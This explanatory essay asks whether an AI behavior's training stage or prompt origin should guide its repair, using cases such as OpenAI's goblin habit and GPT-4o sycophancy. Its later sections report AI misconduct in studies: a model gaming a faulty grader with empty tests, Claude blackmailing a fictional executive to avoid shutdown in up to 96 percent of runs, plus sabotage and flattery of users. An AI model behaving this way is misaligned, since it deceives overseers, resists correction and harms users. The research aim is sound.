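# Why it matters whether an AI behavior comes from pretraining, post-training or the system prompt

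## How a behavior gets into a model, and what it means to name its origin

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and so do AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. What a model writes depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and on the text it is given. Developers train the model in several stages, each with its own data, and other people supply much of the text it is given afterwards. An unwanted behavior can come from any of the training stages or from that text.

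People disagree about how much it matters where a behavior comes from. Some think the origin should determine how dangerous we judge the behavior to be, how we fix it and who is responsible for it. On this view, a tendency learned from text across the web calls for a different response than one caused by a careless line in a chatbot's instructions. Others think origin is a poor guide to these questions, because the stages affect one another and a change at one stage can fix a problem that came from another. Weighing these views requires knowing what the stages are and what it means to say that a behavior "comes from" one of them.

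### The stages in order

Few developers publish the whole training sequence. One that does is the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage of a model family.

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the training software adjusts the model's weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. For Olmo 3, the text came from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and similar sources. The developer chooses and cleans the text, but most of the people who wrote it did not have a language model in mind. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but struggles to refuse harmful requests, as CSET, a policy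 research center at Georgetown University, points out.

Midtraining continues pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents. Ettinger and colleagues used it to add mathematics, code and question-answering. They also included some example instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A further short stage on long documents taught the model to handle longer inputs.

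All training after the base model is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the prompts came largely from public collections, and other companies' models wrote most of the answers, mainly QwQ-32B from Alibaba and R1 from DeepSeek.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Human raters or another model can judge which answer is better. For their reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues instead took every preferred answer from a large Qwen model and every rejected one from a much smaller Qwen model, so that their model would learn from the difference in quality.

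In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies prompts and a grader. The model writes its own answers, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For Olmo 3, programs graded answers that software could check, as in mathematics or code, and another language model graded open-ended chat.

For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues give these amounts and times:

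| Stage | Amount of data | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | about 45 days |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens in each of two parallel runs | about 1.5 days |
| Long-document training | 100 billion tokens | about 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45 billion tokens (2.25 million examples) | about 2 days |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs | 18 hours for a full sweep of settings, several days in practice |
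| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | about 5 days |

An early change takes longer than its own stage does, because each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. A developer who changes the pretraining text has to repeat every later stage too, which takes about 56 days in all on this recipe, compared with about a week for changing the preference pairs.

Supervised fine-tuning used less than one percent as many tokens as pretraining, but token counts are a bad measure of influence. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines Tülu 3, an earlier Allen Institute model. Just 220 of its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning prompts taught the model who had made it. Because of those 220 prompts, it also tended to say that the institute had made other companies' models.

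The borders between stages are not firm either. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, another open model, was trained on 3.2 trillion tokens in its middle stages and 8 trillion in pretraining. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the figures are 150 billion and 5.9 trillion. "Midtraining" can thus add 40 percent to the number of pretraining tokens, or less than 3 percent. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, also list data in the style of supervised fine-tuning among their *pretraining* sources. A behavior that arose "before post-training" therefore did not necessarily come from ordinary web text.

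People other than the developer can also do post-training. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own.

The remaining text does not change the weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's message each time the model runs. The developer writes one for its own chatbot, and a business that builds on the model writes another. Changing it takes about as long as editing a file. The runtime context is everything else the model reads while it works, such as search results, earlier posts in a thread or messages from other agents. Strangers write much of it, and it can change from minute to minute. CSET notes that one misleading message can produce odd or harmful behavior many turns later.

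### Three questions in one word

People who ask where a behavior comes from may want to know what introduced it, what triggers it now, or where to fix it, and these questions can have different answers.

Suppose a writing assistant flatters its users and calls nearly every manuscript brilliant. The developer investigates and finds that preference training introduced the behavior, because raters who compared two comments on a piece of writing usually picked the warmer one. But the assistant flatters users only when the system prompt contains the line "Be encouraging" and the user mentions having written the piece, so the triggers are in the system prompt and the user's message. The developer could hire new raters and redo preference training. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand frank, polite critiques might work as well and take less time, which would make supervised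 fine-tuning the better place to fix the flattery.

The best fix also depends on who is making it. A business that pays for access to the model cannot change the weights, so its best fix is to delete the line from the prompt.

Strictly, "stage of origin" means only the stage that introduced the behavior, and even that may have no single answer. In April 2026, OpenAI's models showed an odd fixation on goblins, which CSET attributes to two post-training processes that compounded each other.

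### Evidence for an origin

The easiest test is an ablation, which removes one element to see whether the behavior changes. For a system prompt, this takes minutes, because a researcher only has to delete a line, rerun the same test conversations and count how often the behavior appears.

Deleting a line from the prompt can show that a model needs the line to flatter often, but not that the line is enough by itself. Suppose the writing assistant flatters in 60 of 100 conversations with the line "Be encouraging" and in 5 of 100 without it. The line makes the difference in that model, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Another company's model, whose raters rewarded candor, might flatter in only 6 of 100 conversations with the same line. To show that the line is enough by itself, a tester would have to add it to models with different training and find that they flatter too. The deletion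 test can also miss a cause. If another line in the prompt, such as "Keep users happy", has the same effect, deleting either one alone changes nothing, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the prompt isn't responsible.

Ablation also works on other runtime text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) ran Olmo 3's reasoning models with an empty reasoning block already in place, so they had to answer without thinking first. This separated the effect of the reasoning format from that of the learned weights.

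One can find the stage at which a behavior entered the weights by running the same prompts through the checkpoints from before and after each stage. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, describes an example in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Before preference training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused requests such as writing a message that spreads false information about a competitor. After preference training, it still refused the bare request but often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a fifty-word limit. The gap was large across 120 prompts, each answered 100 times. The word limit was therefore the trigger for a behavior that preference training caused.

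A jump in a behavior between two checkpoints shows when the behavior changed. It does not show that the later stage would have had the same effect on a different starting model, because the effect also depends on the model that stage starts from. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this point about single training sequences in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* and compare five instead. They trained base models on survey answers that leaned toward one social group, such as a political party, and measured how far the finished model exaggerated the lean. All five sequences began with supervised fine-tuning. The exaggeration was weakest when preference training came next and reinforcement learning last, but it stayed strong when those two stages were swapped, so crediting preference training alone would leave out the effect of the order.

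A still finer approach traces an output to training examples. Murray and colleagues built a tool that does this for bad answers. A language model lists the answer's features and picks those most responsible for the fault. The tool then retrieves the 1,000 most similar features from answers in the training data and counts what the prompts behind those answers have in common. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes writes code that nobody asked for when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. Of the 1,000 matches for this behavior, 831 led to prompts in formal, elaborate language. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

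This is persuasive, but it is a correlation. The search also covered only the supervised fine-tuning data, so it could not have traced the behavior to any other stage.

The strongest evidence of a behavior's origin comes from changing the training data and retraining the model. One of Tülu 3's datasets, of about 11,000 prompts, teaches the model to push back against users, and about 250 of its examples deny false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained with fewer of those 250 examples, the false denials became rarer. They also became rarer when the researchers kept the examples and added others that affirmed true claims about inventions, so even here, fixing the behavior did not require removing its cause. Leaving out the rest of the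 dataset made the model less likely to contradict users in general, which suggests that the 250 examples were not the only cause.

Goodfire's researchers followed the same steps with OLMo 2. They ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely each matched the change in behavior, removed the top 30,000 and repeated preference training. Harmful answers fell by 63 percent, which is good evidence that those pairs contributed. More than a third of the behavior remained, because of pairs that the ranking missed or something else.

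Cost limits retraining. The ranking cost Goodfire about $30 in computing once the tool existed, and preference training is short, but pretraining is far more expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI, and found that this text affected the models' behavior. Each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time. By the times in the table, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 once took nearly a million hours, so nobody will repeat it to find out where one odd habit came from.

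### What an outsider can test

Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service, but they can still find behaviors and narrow down their triggers by varying the input and reading the output. Murray and colleagues did this systematically for models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their software writes about 360 prompts a round, a judging model scores each reply for a chosen fault, and the next round favors the prompt features that went with high scores. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5+8=13, said this was incorrect, and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The researchers could show that such failures persist when the prompt is reworded, but they had to use Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to look for the data behind a failure.

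Developers that sell programmers access to a model usually let them write the system prompt, so an outsider can test the effects of different prompts. In a finished chatbot, an outsider cannot remove a hidden system prompt or separate its effect from that of filters and other software around the model. Developers may not even list the stages of training. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, uses separate indicators for whether a developer discloses all the stages and whether it describes each stage's objective.

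Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the vendor's hidden prompt and filters. If the base model is available too, outsiders can compare its internals and behavior with those of the finished model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Llama and Mistral models in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They found that post-training had left the places where the models store facts almost unchanged. The internal pattern that separates true statements from false ones was also much the same, but the pattern associated with refusing a request was different. This is useful evidence about what post-training changes, but it can't be used to identify the training examples responsible. The base model is also not always available. Ettinger and colleagues mention that Qwen 3 32B was released without one. Most open-weight developers also withhold some or all of their pretraining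 data, as Liu and colleagues complain in their Instella-MoE report.

Only a model with open data allows all of these tests. Olmo 3 is one, as is Instella-MoE, which has a checkpoint from each major stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with all its training data and a checkpoint for each stage of post-training. Outsiders can trace the origins of behaviors in these models and retrain them as far as their budget allows. The leading commercial models are closed, so a claim about which data caused their behavior rests on the developer's word or on analogy with an open model.

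### What happens to a behavior afterwards

Persistence is how well a behavior survives later training that has other aims, and removability is how easily it can be removed on purpose. A behavior can be both persistent and easy to remove. For example, the writing assistant might keep flattering users through weeks of training on mathematics, then stop after an afternoon of training on frank criticism.

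Suppressing a behavior stops it from showing but leaves the model able to produce it, while erasing it removes whatever in the model produces it. A system prompt can only suppress a behavior, because it doesn't change the weights, and Murray and colleagues found that prompts do suppress some of the habits they studied. Retraining may do either, and it is hard to tell which, because a tester who fails to bring a behavior back may just not have found the right prompt.

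Those who want the stage of origin to guide the response claim that the stages differ on five points:

- Behaviors from early training survive later training better than behaviors from late training or from a prompt.
- A behavior that comes from a prompt is easy to remove, and one that comes from pretraining is hard.
- Behaviors in released weights pass into derivative models, which other people make by fine-tuning, merging or compressing those weights or by training on their outputs, while a system prompt stays behind with whoever runs it.
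- An insider can slip a change into a system prompt more easily than into a pretraining run.
- The law may hold a different party responsible depending on whether the behavior came from the original developer, from someone who fine-tuned the model or from the business that wrote the prompt.

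## The case for matching the remedy to the stage of origin

Some unwanted behaviors disappear when someone deletes a sentence from a prompt. Others return in the next model after the developer thought they were gone. People who want the remedy to follow the stage of origin start from this difference, and their argument has three premises:

1. Different people control the stages. A business that builds on someone else's model can usually change only its own system prompt.
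2. Changes travel different distances. A line in a system prompt affects one product, while a change to the weights affects every product that runs on them and can reach later models that the developer trains on this model's answers.
3. Different actions undo them. Deleting a line from a prompt ends its effect with the next conversation, while a habit in the weights stays until somebody changes the weights.

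If the premises hold, a fix at the wrong stage can fail in two ways. It can hide the behavior, as when a business instructs a model not to show a trained habit and the habit returns wherever that instruction is missing. It can also fail to change the behavior, as when a developer retrains a model whose only problem was a bad line in the prompt, then uses the same prompt with the new model.

### Tracing a fault to a stage

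Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, come close to stating this argument outright. When a deployed model succeeds or fails, they ask, "which stage is responsible, and to what extent?" They define a stage's effect by comparing the finished model with the model that would have resulted if that stage's updates had never happened:

effect of stage S = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

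Here x is a test input, θ is the final weights, and γ measures the behavior, for instance as the log-probability the model gives to a certain answer. Computing the second term exactly would mean retraining without the stage, so they estimate it by taking the change each training step made to the weights, approximating how later steps would have carried that change forward, and adding up the results.

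Zhang and colleagues tried this on a language model that they fine-tuned to detect toxic comments. Words for race, gender and religion often appear in training comments labeled "toxic", so a model can learn to rely on those words instead of the insult. The researchers divided the training into ten stretches and estimated how much each contributed to this shortcut. Retraining without the three stretches that contributed most made the model rely on the shortcut less. It relied on the shortcut more when they instead left out the two stretches estimated to weaken it.

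The estimates identified the right stages, but these stages were slices of one fine-tuning run on a small model. The possible error also grows exponentially with the amount of training that follows a stage, so pretraining is the hardest stage to identify confidently as the source of a behavior. Zhang and colleagues call their method "an auditing and diagnostic tool rather than an automatic remedy" because removing the stage responsible for a behavior can have side effects.

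Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) make a more direct recommendation in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two base models on each of two datasets, repeating each combination three times. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. They infer that work on these biases "may benefit from interventions at the pretraining stage, rather than post-training alignment".

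The experiment doesn't fully support this inference. Neither fine-tuning dataset was designed to reduce bias, so the result shows only that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the biases largely in place. It doesn't show that fine-tuning designed to reduce bias would fail, or that changing the pretraining text would work better. The intuition behind the inference also appears in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), which describes alignment after pretraining as reshaping "surface model behavior".

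### Using a prompt against a trained habit

The third premise is easier to test at the other end of the sequence, by checking whether a prompt can override something the model learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) concerns models that misreport a source they are asked to summarize when it conflicts with what alignment training taught them. The researchers first put an instruction to be faithful before every prompt, and five of the fifteen models became less faithful.

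The instruction lowered the faithfulness of Gemma-3 12B, a Google model, by 6.6 percentage points overall and by 26.3 points on one group of sensitive topics. The model had often handled a disputed claim by restating it accurately and adding a separate disclaimer, but the instruction forbade adding any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". The researchers also tried a fix in training, rebuilding the preference pairs so that faithful summaries were the preferred answers and rerunning only that stage. This matched fix cut the faithfulness gap by about half, from 21.6 points to 10.7. An instruction that allowed disclaimers might have narrowed the difference between the two approaches.

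*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader ran a test function that the model could write itself, so a test that checked nothing earned full marks. Before this training, the model never exploited the flaw. Afterward, it did so in 49.8 percent of its answers under the system prompt used in training. A system prompt that explicitly prohibited the exploit had no visible effect, and the rate under it was 53.6 percent.

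Prompts sometimes work better than this. When the same researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, an instruction to refuse them cut acceptance from 100 percent to 26.2 percent, though the model had accepted none before fine-tuning. A developer who relies on a prompt to control a trained habit therefore has to measure the result each time and should expect some of the habit to remain.

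A change to training did stop the cheating. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty whenever the model, run without a special system prompt, drifted from the way it had answered before training. Cheating fell to 0.2 percent or less under every prompt they tried, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy. This is good evidence for repairing trained habits in training. It is weaker evidence that a developer must first find the exact incentive behind those habits, because the penalty works without anyone identifying the exploit.

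### How OpenAI traced the goblins

Finding the incentive behind the model's habit mattered in the goblin episode of 2026. The habit was silly and mostly harmless, but OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how it looked for the cause and what it changed.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff were checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked staff to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. A large percentage rise in a rare word can still amount to few uses, and OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming.

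The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4 the following March, and this time the staff looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

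The habit seemed to grow from one model release to the next, which made OpenAI look beyond the prompt and suspect training. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers to the same task without those words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited.

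This explained the goblins in conversations with the Nerdy personality, but a third of the mentions came from conversations without it, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt in place. The staff therefore tracked how often creature words appeared over the course of training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The model had apparently learned the habit under one prompt and carried it over to others.

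Zhao and colleagues deliberately reproduced this kind of leak by fine-tuning small models to say "goblin" under one system prompt and testing them under others. When the training prompt was the generic "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B used the word in 56.0 percent of its answers under that prompt and in an average of 39.4 percent under different ones. Across four habits and fifteen training prompts, a habit tended to spread further when the training prompt left the model's internal state close to its default.

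Behavior trained under a prompt with a strong personality should then spread less to other prompts than behavior trained under a bland one, and in these experiments it did. After goblin training under a "playful mentor" prompt, which resembles OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the word "goblin" was 61.9 percentage points more common under that prompt than elsewhere. This is roughly consistent with OpenAI's figures, since the rate of goblin mentions can rise by the same proportion outside the Nerdy prompt and still be far lower than under it. The result also suggests that something besides direct transfer helped the habit spread.

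OpenAI found a likely explanation in its supervised fine-tuning data, which includes answers from its own models. The Nerdy reward made goblins more common in those answers, some of the answers became training examples, and the next round of training made the model more likely to mention goblins, whatever the prompt. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model, found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overrepresented, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

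Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues indicates why such recycling matters. They first taught a model to say "goblin" with no system prompt, then continued the goblin training under a specific one. The second round made the model say "goblin" more often, by about the same amount under every prompt. Without the first round, the habit had been mostly limited to the prompt used in training.

### What each remedy could do

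OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. This removed the prompt that triggered most of them but did not change the weights. Removing the prompt would have achieved little in the long run, because GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality and still produced more goblins than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI also removed the reward that favored creatures. Later reinforcement learning would no longer encourage them, but models already trained with the reward kept the habit, and the saved answers still mentioned creatures.

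OpenAI filtered the saved answers, removing training data that contained the creature words so that the next model would not learn the habit by imitation. A crude filter that matched words alone would also remove good answers about frogs. If the reward had remained, each new training run would have produced more answers mentioning goblins, which would also have needed filtering.

More selective repairs are possible within a single stage. A developer can remove the preference pairs responsible, as Goodfire did with OLMo 2, or keep them and adjust the reward, as *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes. Zhao and colleagues also tested their penalty on goblins. It cut use of the word under other prompts from 39.4 percent to 4.5 percent, while the model kept using it under the prompt where it had learned the habit. A similar method might have let OpenAI keep a Nerdy personality that liked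 goblins without spreading the habit to everyone else.

These training fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training began before OpenAI found the cause. When employees tried the model in Codex, they noticed the goblins at once, and the company added an instruction to the standing prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* quotes the instruction from files OpenAI posted publicly. The instruction, which appeared twice, was never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant.

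Adding a line to the system prompt was the quickest remedy and the only one that could help a finished model without more training. Like any prompt, it could only suppress the behavior. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the line, for users who want the creature references back.

OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, so the claim that the reward started the habit rests on the comparison of scores and on the timing. It also did not report how often goblins appeared in any model trained after both training fixes. GPT-5.5 is the strongest evidence, because the habit continued in that model after its most obvious trigger was removed. If OpenAI had traced the goblins in November, when it first counted them, it might have cleaned the data in time.

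### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had faced a more serious problem with much less time to respond. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT for most users. The new version flattered people. It also went along with them in worse ways, which OpenAI later described as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

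OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" and preferred the second, which reminded him of a good outage postmortem.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), points to a change in training as the cause. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, such as a different use of memory and fresher data, this reward seems to have weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that separated the effects of the changes.

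OpenAI applied the fastest remedies first. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and late that night the company edited the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It left revising how it collects and uses feedback for later.

The prompt edit gave OpenAI time, but it did not remove the tendency to please that the model had learned in training. OpenAI does not explain why it chose a rollback over further edits. A likely reason is that it suspected several changes and had not determined which was responsible, whereas it already knew how the old version behaved. To justify a rollback, a developer only needs to know that the problem arrived with the latest update to the weights, not which reward caused it. If an edit to the system prompt had caused the flattery, OpenAI could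 have reversed that edit and kept the rest of the update. Redesigning the rewards requires a much more specific diagnosis, so how precisely a developer must locate the origin depends on the remedy.

A developer that knows where a behavior came from also knows which of its tests to distrust. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI overruled them, partly because a trial with a small share of users had gone well. But such trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data used in the new reward, so a model that has learned to earn approval will tend to do well in them. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and promised to add one.

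### If no single stage was to blame

People cite the goblin case to support matching the remedy to the stage of origin, but critics can use it as a counterexample. A prompt set the playful style, a reward favored creatures within that style, and recycled answers spread them. If the habit had no single stage of origin, the advice seems useless. CSET treats such intertwined causes as normal and warns that, because of them, fixing one problem may make a new kind of attack possible.

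Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the blame for a behavior cannot always be divided into percentages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model mentions goblins in 10 of every 1,000 answers. If the developer had not recycled any answers, the figure would be 4. If it had never used the reward, the figure would be 1, the ordinary rate, because there would have been no surplus goblins to recycle. The effect of recycling is then 6 mentions and the effect of the reward is 9. These add up to 15, although there are only 9 extra mentions to explain.

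OpenAI could choose its repairs without percentages, as long as it knew that the reward was producing goblins and the fine-tuning data was passing them on. Each of those links needed its own repair, so the investigation was useful because it found the loop. An investigator who blamed only the prompt would have retired the personality and been puzzled when goblins still appeared in GPT-5.5. One who found only the contaminated data would have cleaned it, and the next round of reinforcement learning would have contaminated it again.

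Tracing a loop also takes records. OpenAI could trace one because it had kept the answers from reinforcement learning, the scores each reward gave them and the fine-tuning data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) asks developers and the businesses that deploy agents to retain activity logs and documentation, because investigators need them to tell a fault in the system, such as dangerous training data, from a malicious instruction in something the agent read or a simple misunderstanding of the user's request.

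The critics are partly right, however. In the invented example, never using the reward would have prevented all the extra goblins, but dropping it after the developer had saved the answers would not have prevented them all. By the time GPT-5.5 was in training, the habit had moved from the stage where it began into the data for another stage. A developer therefore has to repair every stage that now carries the behavior, and also find the stage where it began to stop it from coming back.

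## The case that origin is a poor guide to the remedy

OpenAI fixed the goblin habit by tracing how it developed during training, but many behaviors can be fixed without knowing their origin. A developer who wants a model to stop flattering people needs training data that makes it stop, and can check whether the data works by running test conversations. The developer may never ask at which stage the model first learned to flatter.

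One argument against choosing a remedy by origin is that fixing a behavior at its source can take much longer than fixing it later. Changing the pretraining text means repeating every later stage, while extra fine-tuning of the finished model takes days at most. If both work, fine-tuning is the sensible choice, even for a fault that began in pretraining. Stages also interact, so how far one stage is responsible for a behavior depends on what came before and after it. Finally, if two models behave identically on every test anyone can devise, and respond identically to every attempted repair, a difference in their histories seems to give no reason to treat them differently.

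Few researchers defend this whole position. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study of Olmo 3 discussed below, comes closest, arguing that tracing a behavior to training data does not explain it. Most of the other support is evidence from people who also investigate origins and think the work is worthwhile.

### Repair by trial and error

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a failure can be repaired without knowledge of its origin. The researchers gave AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to repair, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each agent searched the research literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, checked the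 scores on public safety benchmarks and tried again. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three such benchmarks for privacy violations. An agent can follow all these steps without knowing which stage caused the failure.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and largely preserved the models' general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse than the best agents.

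Someone had already described each of these failures and built a test for it. A developer who meets a new failure has no benchmark to improve on and does not know how far the problem extends. Anthropic was in that position in 2025, when its models blackmailed people in a test.

### Why Claude blackmailed a fictional executive

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which Claude Opus 4 monitors the email of an invented company, Summit Bridge. It learns that an executive named Kyle Johnson is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. By Anthropic's count, Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs. The scenario was deliberately lurid, and Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was to have "something to describe to policymakers".

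Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- **Bad reward:** the training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged this behavior.
- **Spillover:** the behavior had carried over from other training, such as training for technical skills.
- **Gap:** safety training had not covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on its pretraining prior, the behavior it had learned from its pretraining text.

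They now think the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses to read email or send messages. That was enough for a chatbot, but they argue that when the model was given tools and a goal, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as the AI in such a story would.

One test of this idea changed only the AI's name. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good conduct to the character called Claude, so the conduct only partly carried over to other names. But the rate was still quite high under the name Claude, so the name could not explain the whole problem. The result also shows only where the safety training stopped working, not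 where the tendency to sabotage came from.

### The repairs

Kutasov and colleagues made all their repairs after pretraining. They tried the obvious one first. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had declined the unethical option. Misconduct, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent.

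The researchers reduced misconduct much more by changing how the assistant declined. While generating the transcripts, they added an instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. The assistant then tended to explain its ethical reasons instead of simply continuing with its assigned task. The researchers deleted the instruction before training on the answers, and misconduct fell to about 3 percent. With 85 million tokens of such transcripts instead of 30 million, it fell to about 1 percent.

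In another dataset, which looked much less like the tests, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one transcript, a security engineer at a power company asks how much of the grid automated defenses should be able to shut down without a person's approval. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Three million tokens of this advice improved behavior as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios, which had 28 times as much data. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misconduct was 19 percent, so the quality of the answers mattered far more than their resemblance to the test.

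The last repair targeted the pretraining prior. The researchers trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. They then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. Blackmail fell from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the stories were not written to be about blackmail. This repair is hard to place on either side of the debate. It came after pretraining, but it used pretraining-style text because the researchers thought the problem came from pretraining.

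The drops from 65 percent and 22 percent were measured on different starting models with different tests, so they can't be used to rank the repairs. Still, the ethical advice worked without any attempt to change what the model had learned about AIs from stories, which supports the view that origin is a poor guide to the remedy.

Another result complicates this case. Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A model therefore has to be judged on tests that its training did not imitate. To choose those tests, developers need a record of the training they used to fix a fault,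 even if they have no interest in where the fault came from.

### Does the cure identify the cause?

A remedy can work whatever caused the behavior. For example, stories about good AIs might reduce blackmail even if stories about bad AIs had never caused it, because enough good examples could also outweigh the effect of a flawed reward in training.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a small Claude model and found that misconduct fell during the run, even in a version that had never seen the special documents. They count this against both the bad-reward and the spillover explanations. It is reasonable evidence against a bad reward in the safety training, but much weaker evidence against spillover, because the run used only environments that target harmlessness. If training in coding or other skills had caused the blackmail, this experiment would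 have left out the cause.

The starting blackmail rate of 65 percent is stronger evidence, because that model had gone through only pretraining and a small amount of generic chat training. The blackmail therefore did not require the long post-training of a released model, which is the cause proposed in both rival explanations.

There is also direct evidence of a gap in the original training. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to their chat-based safety exercises. Although the tools were never useful for the task and the users' requests stayed the same, scores on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster than with plain chat exercises. The effect was small, but it is what one would expect if the original training had covered too narrow a range of formats.

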